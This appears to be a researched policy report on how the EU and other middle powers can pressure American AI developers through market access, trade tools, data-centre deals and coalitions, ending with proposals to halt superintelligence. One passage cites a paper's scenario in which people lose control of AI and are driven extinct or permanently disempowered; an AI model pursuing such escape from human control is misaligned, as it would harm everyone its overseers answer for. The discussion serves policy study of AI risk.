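Requests for information are a fairly easy test of political will. They take some of the companies' time and cause some embarrassment, but the American government has little reason to start a trade dispute over them. Ordering a company to withdraw a leading model would be much harder, because European businesses would lose a tool they relied on and the American government might treat the order as an attack on a strategic industry.

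Political attention can also strengthen a regulator. After the Hugging Face hack, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to be more active. A series of serious incidents might make it harder for the Commission to do nothing, even under American pressure not to act.

Schwab and colleagues argue instead that middle powers have largely done what Leicht recommends, since most of their rules already apply to the people who buy, deploy or distribute AI. Schwab and colleagues see more promise in closing the gap between testing and enforcement. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a public body for evaluating models, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests the models that companies choose to submit and can't order changes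 to them.

Governments could give these institutes legal powers without waiting for an international agreement. This would help most in large markets, since a developer could leave a small country rather than obey its order. Iradukunda suggests that smaller countries could instead send evidence of serious incidents to the AI Office, which can demand documents and restrict a model's sale. They would rely on the office to take up their case, but would not need to threaten a large American company themselves.

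Leicht's alternative also has a drawback. Rules on deployment can protect patients, workers and voters from bad uses of AI, but they leave developers free to decide how capable the next model will be, how carefully to test it and when it is safe enough to release. This may be acceptable to a country that mainly wants access to AI and protection from its misuse.

An order from the AI Office to change a frontier model would test these arguments better than anything has so far. If an American developer made the change worldwide, that would support Iradukunda, while a change only for European users would support Christoph. If the Commission dropped the order under pressure from Washington, Leicht would have been right about the politics.

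## Granting or refusing access to the market

A government can pressure an AI company by making the company's local sales depend on a change. The company then has to decide whether those sales are worth making the change. The government might get what it wants even if its rules have no effect abroad.

There are several ways to do this:

- ban a product, or suspend it until the company changes it
- allow it only on conditions, such as passing an outside test
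- buy from other companies for government offices, hospitals and the armed forces
- tax the company's local revenue
- refuse permission or electricity for its data centres.

A ban threatens the most revenue, but it also takes the product away from everyone who uses it. Taxes and purchasing decisions are easier to adjust. Refusing a data centre deprives the company of computing capacity that it could have used to serve customers anywhere.

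### How much revenue does Anthropic earn in the EU?

Anthropic published detailed accounts in 2026 as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In the first nine months of the year, its revenue was $23.47 billion in the United States and $9.77 billion elsewhere, according to *Anthropic前三季度美国市场营收235亿美元 国际市场营收98亿美元* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网. Foreign customers therefore provided 29% of its revenue, down from about a third in 2025, according to the site's earlier report, *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026).

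Neither report gives a figure for the EU, so the estimate here is partly guesswork. The EU produces about 30% of the world's economic output outside the United States and China. It is also richer than most of the remaining countries, so its share of Anthropic's foreign sales could be as high as 50%. A share of 30% to 50% of foreign sales equals 9% to 15% of Anthropic's total revenue, and the calculations below use 12%.

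*Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research company Sacra, estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October. On that basis, the EU market would be worth about $9.6 billion a year. Losing it would cost Anthropic somewhat less, because the company would no longer pay for the computing that European customers use.

Now suppose the EU threatens to exclude Anthropic from its market unless the company adds a safeguard to its models worldwide, at a hypothetical cost of 8% of its revenue. The table shows how Anthropic's best response changes with circumstances.

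| Situation | Annual loss from leaving the EU | Annual cost of the safeguard | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue as in October 2026 | $9.6 billion | $6.4 billion | Add the safeguard |
| Revenue outside the EU doubles and EU revenue stays the same | $9.6 billion | $12.0 billion | Leave the EU |
| Computing capacity is so scarce that other customers would replace four-fifths of the lost sales | $1.9 billion | $6.4 billion | Leave the EU |

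The second row matters because the accounts suggest that Anthropic's American business is growing faster than its foreign business. Some evidence supports the third row too. Sacra reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on expensive short-term computing in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its long-term computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and expected it to need more. Anthropic could therefore move some of its European capacity to customers elsewhere, though probably not four-fifths of it at the same price.

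A demand for outside tests costing $100 million a year would be worth accepting in every row. A demand to delay development would be much harder to enforce. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, so being three months behind could cost it up to $15 billion a year if new models were responsible for all of that growth. They probably weren't, but even $10 billion would be more than it earns in the EU.

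Anthropic may also value research more than one would guess from its current sales. Mowshowitz describes its main business plan as using AI to develop better AI, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it cannot do this. If Anthropic believes this, a serious limit on its research would threaten nearly all of its future revenue, and access to any single foreign market would not be worth accepting such a limit.

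The EU has more leverage over a single company than over the whole industry. Sacra notes that many businesses use both Anthropic and OpenAI and switch between them as new models appear. If the EU excluded only Anthropic, its customers could move to a rival, perhaps permanently, and some multinationals might also switch in their offices outside the EU. If the EU excluded every American developer, they would all lose revenue, but none would lose customers to the others, and European customers would have far fewer alternatives.

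### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Italy was the first Western country to try refusing a leading AI company access to its market. On 31 March 2023 its data protection authority announced that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority said that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did nothing to check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the same day.

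The authority then published a list of conditions, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after meeting most of them. The company explained more clearly how it trained its models on personal data and gave Europeans a form to object to this use. People could also ask OpenAI to delete false statements about them. Returning users had to confirm that they were adults, or teenagers with a parent's permission, and new users had to give their date of birth.

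OpenAI made real changes within four weeks, but none of them affected what the model could do. They were also cheap, because OpenAI didn't have to retrain its model or remove anyone's data from it. In the same week it gave users worldwide a setting to keep their conversations out of training, but it said it had been working on this for months, so Italy deserves little of the credit.

The risk that other EU countries would follow Italy explains why OpenAI moved so fast better than the loss of Italian sales does. The same privacy law applies throughout the EU, and European regulators set up a joint task force on ChatGPT two weeks after the Italian order. OpenAI's Italian revenue was apparently less than €1 million, since it complained that the €15 million fine the authority imposed in December 2024 was nearly 20 times what it had earned in Italy during the period in question.

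The Chinese developer DeepSeek reacted differently in January 2025, when the Italian authority asked how it handled personal data. It replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. When South Korea suspended downloads of the app in February, however, DeepSeek revised its privacy policy to get them restored in April. Neither country asked for a change to the model itself, which anyone could download and run without DeepSeek's help.

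### Products that companies kept out of Europe

A company can also threaten to leave a market. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. A few days later he said it had no plans to leave. Other companies have held products back.

| Product | Dispute | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard, 2023 | The Irish privacy regulator wanted more information | It reached the EU two months after its wider launch |
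| Apple Intelligence, 2024 | Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on very large online platforms | It reached EU iPhones about five months after American ones |
| Meta's Llama models that process images, 2024 | Meta blamed unpredictable regulation | The licence for the next generation, released in April 2025, still excluded EU companies |

Google and Apple entered the European market after a delay of a few months. Google first addressed some of the regulator's concerns, so the delay gave Europe part of what it wanted. Meta gave its Llama models away, so it had little direct revenue to lose by keeping them out of Europe, and it did so for longer.

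Leicht thinks the European market used to be big enough to make technology companies accept the cost of its rules, but that this is starting to change. The examples support a weaker claim, that companies still want to sell in Europe but no longer feel they have to launch there on the same day as in the United States. If European businesses start falling behind their competitors, technology companies may be able to use even a short delay as a threat.

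It is hard to say whether these absences changed any European law. The EU has postponed some of the AI Act's rules, but large European companies had also asked for a delay, so the absences were at most one reason for it. The Digital Markets Act stayed in force.

### American retaliation for taxes and fines

The US government may retaliate on the company's behalf, and it can target industries unrelated to AI. The revenue calculation omits this risk because it covers only the middle power and the company.

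Canada introduced a 3% tax on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, backdated to 2022. American companies were due to make their first payment, around $2 billion, on 30 June 2025. On 27 June, President Trump broke off trade talks and promised new tariffs within a week. Canada dropped the tax on 29 June.

Canada sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States, so it stood to lose far more than the tax would have raised. In return, trade talks resumed, but that August the United States still raised its tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%. Britain, however, kept a similar 2% tax when it made a trade deal with the United States in May 2025, so American objections do not always succeed.

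The EU has a much larger economy than Canada and has resisted more. In August 2025 Trump threatened to put tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory, and to restrict their access to American chips. In December his trade officials named several European companies that might face fees or restrictions in the United States, including the French AI developer Mistral. In June 2026 he threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries planning new digital taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

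The dispute intensified in July 2026. American lawmakers urged Trump to investigate two EU laws, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online content (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). They wanted him to use Section 301, an American law that permits tariffs in response to unfair trade practices. The European Commission then found that Google had broken the Digital Markets Act by how it ranked search results and by restricting app developers from directing customers to other offers. It fined Google €890 million (Ingham, 2026, *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*). Trump responded by threatening the EU with new tariffs (Campbell, 2026, *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine*). He announced a Section 301 investigation and accused the EU of "robbing" American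 companies and taxpayers (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*).

American threats have therefore not stopped the EU from enforcing its digital laws, though they may have made it more cautious. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, and the July fine was well under 1% of Google's. But the Commission seldom imposes fines close to the maximum, and it would have had reasons to start low even without the threats.

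In November the United States proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods, with public comments due by 5 January 2027, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). The legal basis is a finding by USTR (2026), the American trade office, about excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies, not about digital rules. The rate also matches the one the EU accepted in its 2025 trade deal. Both facts suggest that the tariff is not retaliation for the Google fine. Still, a government with several legal grounds for tariffs can raise or lower them for reasons it does not state, and European officials have to consider that before they order an American AI company to withdraw a model.

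### How the Anti-Coercion Instrument works

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023, applies when another country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or one of its members change a policy. A tariff threatened over a fine on Google fits this definition far better than the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, which came with no demand.

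The procedure has five steps:

1. The Commission decides whether to examine a case. An examination normally takes up to four months.
2. If the Commission finds coercion, it asks the Council, where national governments vote, to confirm this. The Council normally has eight to ten weeks.
3. The Commission asks the other country to stop and tries to negotiate a solution.
4. If negotiation fails, the Commission can propose countermeasures, such as tariffs, export restrictions, limits on services and investment, or exclusion from public contracts. A qualified majority of member states can reject them.
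5. The EU lifts the measures once the coercion ends.

The Council vote in the second step needs a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Ireland together have about 37% of the population, so those four could block a finding on their own. Each sells a lot to the United States or hosts American companies, and so would have reason to hesitate.

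*Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a November 2026 paper from the Global Trade Policy Observatory (GTPO), argues that the vote comes too early because governments start worrying about retaliation when they only have to decide whether coercion is taking place. GTPO collected 27 public cases of economic coercion against member states since 2016. The countries targeted or particularly exposed never came close to a majority. The most in any one case was seven, and 12 member states did not appear in the data at all.

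GTPO's figures show that a targeted country always needs support from others, but they don't show that the others would refuse it. They are also less relevant to American tariffs on the whole EU, which would affect every member to some extent. The EU has never imposed a countermeasure under the instrument, even during its tariff dispute with the United States in 2025. Many European governments did not want to risk losing American support for Ukraine, and some preferred a 15% tariff to a trade war.

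The instrument might deter a threat without anyone using it. In January 2026 French President Emmanuel Macron called for its use when Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland, and Trump withdrew the threat a few days later. But financial markets had also fallen, and there were talks about the island's security, so nobody can say how much the instrument contributed.

GTPO proposes that the Commission alone should decide whether coercion exists, while national governments keep control over the response. It also proposes published indicators that would oblige the Commission to start an examination. These changes would make a finding more likely, but governments would still face the hardest decision, which is whether to accept losses of their own.

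According to Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, France and Germany are pushing for a faster tool like the American Section 301, which could close whole markets to Chinese goods. A faster tool would also help in an AI dispute. The first two steps of the present procedure could take about six months, while Washington lifted its June order after eighteen days.

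### Offering data centres in exchange for model access

A country can also use its market as an incentive. AI developers need electricity, land and permits for data centres, as well as large customers who will sign long contracts. A government can offer these in exchange for guaranteed access to a developer's models.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast about AI, Leicht proposed what he calls compute-for-access. A middle power would help a developer build a large data centre, and in return the developer would promise to release its models there on the same terms as in the American commercial market. Leicht thinks an offer of about one gigawatt of capacity, ready within one to two years, would probably be enough. Developers are short of computing capacity, and some would like to depend less on American politics and on whether American communities will accept more data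 centres. But they can't wait four years for a data centre to be built.

Leicht would rather middle powers made deals with companies than with the US government. He points to Britain's technology agreement with Washington, which stalled after American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks in December 2025. A deal with a company is less exposed to disputes about other subjects, but companies can also change their plans. OpenAI, for example, pulled back from its planned data centre project in Britain, citing copyright rules and energy prices.

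No country seems to have obtained this kind of guarantee yet. The United Arab Emirates had to work hard just to get permission to import American chips for its data centres, and was in no position to ask for more. Negotiations over a project in Norway, which began with OpenAI and later passed largely to Microsoft, started before guaranteed access became an urgent concern. The EU asked the American government directly for guaranteed access to American chips and models, but did not get it. Reiners reports that this was the main request of the EU's senior digital official, Roberto Viola, when he went to Washington in the summer of 2026 to sign an agreement on AI supply chains.

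#### What would enforce the deal?

Leicht expects the developer to defend the agreement in Washington. If the US government planned to restrict exports of a model, the developer and Nvidia would ask for an exemption for the host country, because both would have contracts to honour and expensive foreign data centres to protect. Leicht thinks officials would often grant one, provided someone in the discussion had a reason to bring it up.

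This is a form of leverage, but it depends on a company persuading its own government, and a contract cannot override an American export control. In June, Anthropic obeyed the government's order at once and then negotiated its removal. Leicht says the order would not have broken a promise of equal access, because Americans lost the models too. That is a fair reading, but it means the promise would have given little protection against such an order.

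Equal access to commercial models would not include versions reserved for security work, such as Mythos 5. For those, Leicht expects the United States to demand strict security standards and checks for Chinese connections. His interviewer, Tom Reed, cited a *Wired* report that Washington had ordered the June suspension partly because Anthropic had given Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that American officials linked to China. If the report is correct, a developer's foreign partners can lead Washington to impose restrictions as well as give it a reason to lift them.

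Leicht's *Import Imperatives* recommends that governments protect buyers by signing framework agreements that cover their own use of AI and set guarantees for private companies.

| Risk | Leicht's protection |
|---|---|
| The developer raises prices or supplies a weaker model | Contracts and software that make it easy to change models |
| The developer gives scarce computing capacity to other customers | Several suppliers in different countries, and some data centres at home |
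| The developer or its government cuts off access | Secure domestic data centres for national security work, and a weaker model from an ally as a fallback |

A host country controls the electricity supply and the permits, which would give it another means of enforcement, though Leicht does not emphasise it. The country could refuse to let the data centre expand or, in a serious dispute, shut it down. If computing capacity is scarce, this would hurt the developer quickly. But a government that did it once would struggle to attract another data centre, and the developer could still withhold the model.

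Compute-for-access could also make an AI leader harder to constrain, because a developer with another gigawatt of power can serve more customers or train larger models. A government could ask for safety tests as well as access, but it would then compete with countries that offered the same electricity and asked for less.

### The cost of refusing better AI

The main objection to market exclusion is that the excluding country gives up a useful technology, and loses more each year as the technology improves. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* describes three kinds of loss. Companies with weaker AI may lose customers to foreign competitors. Officials may struggle with a flood of legal challenges and regulatory filings written with better AI. And criminals and hostile states would not obey the ban, so hospitals and banks might have to defend themselves with weaker tools than their attackers use.

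The EU's economy produces about $21 trillion a year. If losing the best models reduced that output by 0.1%, the EU would lose $21 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic would lose in the earlier example. At 1%, the cost would be $210 billion. A company that believed these numbers would doubt that the EU would keep a ban in place for long.

Evidence from Italy is less alarming, although it dates from a time when the technology was much weaker. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first estimated that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the two working days after ChatGPT was blocked. When they repeated the analysis with a larger group, they found that less experienced programmers had produced more without it, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. Many Italians also got around the block. Two days are too short to show what a country would lose over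 a year, especially now that companies give AI agents much longer tasks.

Supporters of market leverage can reply that if the EU excluded one developer and its rivals remained, customers would lose only the difference between the best model and the next best. This works well when the rivals have already accepted the demand, as most did with the EU's Code of Practice, but it fails when the whole industry refuses.

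Models that anyone can download also limit the damage, because nobody can switch off a copy that a company already runs. Reiners considers the leading Chinese models of this kind comparable to American models and much cheaper to run. Leicht puts them about a generation behind and doubts that Chinese developers will keep releasing their best work. Either way, a European government would be replacing dependence on American companies with some dependence on Chinese ones.

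Preferring domestic suppliers for government work would cost less than a ban, since private businesses could still buy what they liked. Leicht warns that such preferences tend to grow, because a government that has invested in a national AI company has a reason to protect it with special rules and guaranteed contracts. Public employees then end up with worse tools. He says French civil servants, for example, often give up on their official video-call software and use the telephone. This is a good argument against permanent protection, but a government could favour another supplier for a limited time while it negotiated a particular change.

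The objection also leaves out how much more the companies now have to lose. OpenAI earned less than €1 million in Italy in the period covered by the fine, whereas Anthropic may now earn more than $9 billion a year in the EU. A ban would therefore hurt both sides more than it would have in 2023. Europe's position gets weaker only if its losses grow faster than the companies' losses, which they probably will if customers gain much more from AI than they pay for it.

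A government could reduce its own losses by refusing only the next model and leaving the current one on sale. Its hospitals and businesses would keep the tools they already used, while the developer would lose the new sales it was counting on to pay for its data centres. The EU could hold out this way for weeks or months, long enough to insist on a safety test. After a year, as the gap between the two models widened, European companies would ask their own governments to give in.

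## Pooling leverage in a coalition

A middle power that withholds machines or closes its market faces the American response alone. After the June 2026 suspension, the venture capitalist Judith Dada suggested in *The Economist* that several middle powers instead combine what they control. Ward-Jackson developed the idea in *The Future's Not Set*, proposing that they bargain together for access to frontier American models.

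The table lists the assets in Dada's coalition, as Ward-Jackson summarises them, and suggests how the members might use each one.

| Member | Asset | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | Withhold machines, upgrades or maintenance |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Withhold shipments |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment | Withhold equipment and parts |
| Canada and Norway | Energy | Offer or refuse power for data centres |
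| Germany | Industrial data | Offer or refuse it for training AI |
| Britain | Talent and security expertise | Offer or refuse help with testing and security |

Only the Dutch, Korean and Japanese assets could stop chip factories. The others work better as incentives, since Norwegian electricity matters only to a company that wants a data centre in Norway, and British engineers can take jobs in California. The list leaves out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI processors but could hardly join a campaign against the United States, because it relies on the US for protection.

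Bargaining with pooled chokepoints is appealing partly because it costs less than jointly building a frontier model, which Leicht had put at $500 billion. Ward-Jackson replies that the chokepoints already exist, whereas governments could spend the money on a model and still fail. Either plan needs governments that will stay together under American pressure, so Ward-Jackson would try bargaining first and, if it failed, use the same coalition to build a model.

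This probably understates how harmful failure would be. Members might have endured tariffs and lost customers for nothing, and American companies would have started looking for other suppliers. Governments that had just watched their partners give in would also hesitate to share a $500 billion project with them.

### How combining chokepoints would help

Combining chokepoints adds less to the damage than one might expect. If South Korea stopped shipping memory, manufacturers could not finish most AI processors, so adding a Dutch embargo would make little immediate difference.

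A coalition would close off more substitutes than a country acting alone. Chipmakers that lost access to ASML's DUV machines could turn to Nikon, unless Japan joined the embargo too. The members' embargoes would also take effect at different speeds. The loss of memory chips would hurt AI companies first, while the lack of new lithography machines would do more damage each year.

Ward-Jackson wants a coalition mainly to counter American escalation dominance. A coalition would have more ways to respond if Washington extended a dispute to trade, banking or defence. Punishing seven economies at once would also cost the United States more than punishing one, because American companies would pay more for imports from all of them.

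Washington could put the same tariff on all seven members, so acting together would not necessarily reduce each member's punishment to a seventh. All seven are also American military allies, so a larger coalition would not make up for their dependence on American protection.

### When leaving the coalition pays

Ward-Jackson accepts that the United States might pick off the members one by one. An example with invented numbers shows why this would be hard to prevent.

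Suppose a coalition has five members, and the AI leader concedes only if all five hold out. The concession is worth 30 to each member and the dispute costs each of them 10, so each gains 20 overall. If any member leaves, the campaign fails and every member that stayed loses 20. The leader offers each member a private deal, such as a lower tariff, worth 8.

| The member's choice | If the other four stay | If any of them leaves |
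|---|---|---|
| Stay | +20 | −20 |
| Take the private deal | +8 | +8 |

If a member thinks the chance that all the others will stay is *P*, it does better to stay when

20*P* − 20(1 − *P*) > 8, or *P* > 70%.

If the other four decide independently, the member has to be about 91.5% sure of each one to be 70% sure of all four, because 0.915<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.70. In a coalition of ten that needed every member, it would have to be 96% sure of each of the others.

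Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. Everyone may stay because they expect the others to, or everyone may leave because nobody wants to be the last one left.

If the leader raises its offer to 25, even a member who is certain that the others will stay does better by leaving. The leader needs only one member to accept. If conceding to the whole coalition would cost the leader 40, it saves money by paying one member 25 to leave, and the other four lose 20 each.

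A real coalition could survive some departures. Losing Norway would matter much less than losing the Netherlands, but Washington would know this and make its best offer to the Dutch.

The United States already deals with many of these countries separately, and Japan, South Korea and the EU each negotiated their own tariff terms. In the interview summarised in *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht suggested that Britain, South Korea and Japan might prefer their bilateral deals with Washington to a joint model project. They might also prefer those deals to joining an embargo. Japan and South Korea would also have to trust each other, only seven years after Japan restricted South Korea's supply of chip materials.

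### Making it harder to leave

A coalition could improve its chances if its members committed themselves before a dispute began. In the table, any member that leaves forfeits its deposit, while members that stay get theirs back whatever happens.

| Arrangement | Gain from leaving | A member stays if it puts the chance that all the others will stay above |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, private deal worth 8 | 8 | 70% |
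| A shared reserve halves the loss from failure | 8 | 60% |
| Each member has paid a deposit of 15 | −7 | 33% |
| The same deposit, but a private deal worth 25 | 10 | 75% |

In *Programmable Sovereignty*, García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) propose that countries outside the United States and China pool enough computing capacity to keep critical services running if a foreign supplier cuts them off. They claim only that this would let a country survive the interruption and negotiate, not that it would end dependence. Members would also have another reason to stay in the coalition if leaving meant losing their share of the computers.

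Compensation would help if the leader concentrated its retaliation on one member. Suppose one country bore the dispute's entire cost of 50. Even if the coalition won, that country would end up 20 worse off while the others gained 30 each, so it would accept almost any private deal with the leader. If the other four each paid it 10, all five would be back to a gain of 20. A fund that already held the money would be more convincing than a promise to pay during a trade war.

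Automatic countermeasures would increase the members' confidence in one another. If each member is 85% confident in each of the others, staying is worth about 1 on average, so each member takes the private deal worth 8. If a treaty required all of them to restrict exports simultaneously, without another vote, and this raised their confidence to 95%, staying would be worth about 13.

But automatic measures can start a dispute nobody wanted, or make one harder to end. Governments might refuse to give up that much discretion. EU countries haven't done so even among themselves, since the Anti-Coercion Instrument requires them to vote on whether coercion has occurred before any response.

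### Pax Silica

No group of middle powers has jointly threatened to withhold AI inputs from the United States or China, so evidence about how such a coalition would behave is indirect. Much of it comes from groups formed for other purposes.

Pax Silica is the most prominent of these groups. The United States launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips, energy and computing for AI, and to reduce its partners' dependence on China. Early participants included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. The founding declaration is not legally binding, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes it as a political signal that introduced no new semiconductor policies.

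The EU took months to join Pax Silica. On 27 March 2026 its members failed to authorise the European Commission to negotiate, because France would have voted against it, according to Agence Europe's *Semiconductors*. French critics saw Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonise" Europe, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. Agence Europe's *'Pax Silica' and semi-conductors* (2026) reports that France denied being alone, claiming that seven other countries had also asked for clarification and objected to Washington's refusal to negotiate.

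Finland and Sweden had joined on their own. This weakened the EU's position, because Washington could recruit member states without offering the whole bloc anything.

France and the other doubters gave way after the Commission offered guarantees about how Pax Silica would work and what say national governments would have, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. Member states approved EU participation on 3 June without discussion (Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US 'Pax silica' initiative* (2026)). There is no sign that the delay won anything from Washington.

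The EU, Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica at a summit in Washington on 23 June, according to Stratfor's *EU, U.S., China* (2026). However, the Elcano Royal Institute had already counted the Netherlands as a member. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama were due to join the same week, bringing the total to 24 (Tao (2026), in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*).

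The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was still in force on the day the EU joined Pax Silica. Washington wanted the EU's signature, and Pax Silica was apparently the agreement Roberto Viola went to sign when he asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models. The EU signed without the guarantee. It had tried to bargain, but its members had approved joining before the order was issued, and refusing to sign a non-binding declaration would have been a weak threat.

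The EU's decision to join Pax Silica drew both support and criticism. The Commission said in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that joining would strengthen supply chains and create opportunities for European companies. *Europe Should Build AI Leverage, Not an AI Wall*, from the American law and economics institute ICLE, called joining "the right move". Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) objected that the EU had joined without a debate in the European Parliament or a published impact assessment.

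#### Whose leverage does it pool?

Pax Silica benefits its members. If China restricted rare earth exports, for example, Japan would benefit from new refineries in friendly countries. But the group's leverage is directed at China, and the United States decides much of how the group works. Elcano distinguishes the allies inside Pax Silica from clients, which can buy American chips and models but would get lower priority in a crisis. The United States decides which countries are allies and which are clients.

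A draft letter from the US State Department would go further. According to Brookings' account of an August 2026 Reuters report, the draft tells governments that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Its immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation that Kazakhstan, a Pax Silica member, had also joined. But the wording doesn't mention China and could also cover a coalition of Dutch, Korean and Japanese suppliers. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter.

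In November the United States proposed turning Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact, and wanted countries to endorse it in San Francisco on the 15th. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries objected to vague definitions, the terminology on superintelligence and the risk to their freedom to regulate. European governments can evidently object together to an American text, but they would give up far more by withholding machines.

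So far, Pax Silica has pooled its members' supply-chain assets mainly to serve an American strategy. It gives them no joint procedure for pressuring Washington, and a member that proposed one might have to leave.

### Coalitions that would reduce dependence

Brookings prefers a coalition that makes its members harder to coerce. Under what it calls "modular sovereignty", Europe, Japan and South Korea would share what needs scale, such as large training runs and computing centres, while each country kept control over how it used AI. They would buy and stockpile AI processors together and favour one another's products in hospitals, power grids and other critical services.

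The plan would still depend on American technology. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing AI for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Brookings expects Washington to react badly even to this friendlier kind of coalition, perhaps by attaching conditions to chip exports. It recommends presenting the effort as a way to strengthen supply chains, and estimates the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years.

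*Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026), a plan from the Bennett School at Cambridge, favours small groups of countries with complementary skills. One example is the supply chain for chips that use light to carry data, in which French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies make different parts. Liu calls the aim "balanced interdependence" and argues it would spread leverage evenly enough to deter coercion by a superpower.

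That conclusion goes beyond the example. The companies depend on one another because they specialise, but their governments have not agreed to defend one another's access. One of the companies is also American, so the United States would belong to the group meant to deter it.

The Quincy Institute's *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures* uses a new database and finds a rapid increase in technology agreements between middle powers, including India, Germany, France, South Korea and Japan. These agreements cover cooperation in fields such as energy, data and finance. They may build some of the trust that a pooled embargo would need, but cooperation is much harder when countries are offered rewards for leaving, as members of an embargo could be.

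Reducing dependence and applying pressure can also support each other. A country that can keep its hospitals running during a cut-off has less to fear from retaliation, so its threats are more credible. The coalition Brookings describes could therefore increase its members' leverage, even though Brookings opposes using chokepoints for pressure.

### Proposals to prevent superintelligence

Some AI safety advocates want a coalition to do more than secure access to models. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, by Amadori and colleagues, proposes using trade restrictions to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from developing artificial superintelligence (ASI). ASI here means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all economically important work.

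Their reasons come from an earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which argues that once AI can do most AI research, the leading country's advantage will keep growing until it can dominate every other country. A race would then end in one of three ways: the winner would dominate the rest, people would lose control of AI and be driven extinct or permanently disempowered, or a country that saw itself losing would start a war. Middle powers could ally with one side and hope that it won, avoided disaster and then respected their independence. The paper calls this the "Vassal's Wager".

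The proposed agreement would work roughly as follows:

1. Countries sign, but the agreement takes effect only when the signatories represent at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population.
2. Members accept limits and inspections on their own AI development.
3. They restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and restrict imports of non-members' AI services.
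4. If a country pursues more dangerous research outside the inspection system, all members impose penalties together, rising from stricter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation.
5. In extreme cases, members may treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.

The threshold protects the first countries to sign, because they do not have to confront a superpower until enough others have joined. The population requirement would be harder to meet than the output requirement. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Norway produce more than a quarter of the world's output but have only about 9% of its people, so they would need India or several other populous countries to join before the agreement could take effect.

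Fixed penalties imposed at the same time are meant to make the coalition predictable and spread any retaliation across its members. Amadori and colleagues hope that membership would become more attractive as the group grew, until the United States or China could gain more by joining than by racing and neither wanted to be the last major power outside.

Amadori's proposal conflicts with Ward-Jackson's, and one coalition could not pursue both for long. Ward-Jackson's members would threaten to withhold inputs so that they could keep buying American AI, whereas Amadori's would restrict those purchases.

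#### Would trade pressure be enough?

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the plan honest about what stopping ASI would require but considers it politically impossible. It is "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps", and any member could gain a great deal by defecting. Leicht also thinks using positions in the chip supply chain to halt AI would be economic suicide, although desperate governments might eventually try it.

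In the invented game, a deal worth 25 would tempt a member to leave. A country that expected AI to transform its economy might leave for far less, because staying would also mean giving up the technology. Penalties for leaving would help, but they would probably work only if members believed that ASI threatened their survival. That belief would change the payoffs more than any treaty clause, since no private deal is worth much to a government that expects ASI to destroy or subjugate its country.

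A coalition may find some support inside the leading countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with AI risk, which found that 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. It also uses game theory to argue that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium. But Americans who want their own government to be careful would not necessarily welcome a foreign embargo. Leicht expects Americans to find such a plan offensive, and warns that promoting it could harm the reputation of AI safety advocates in the United States.

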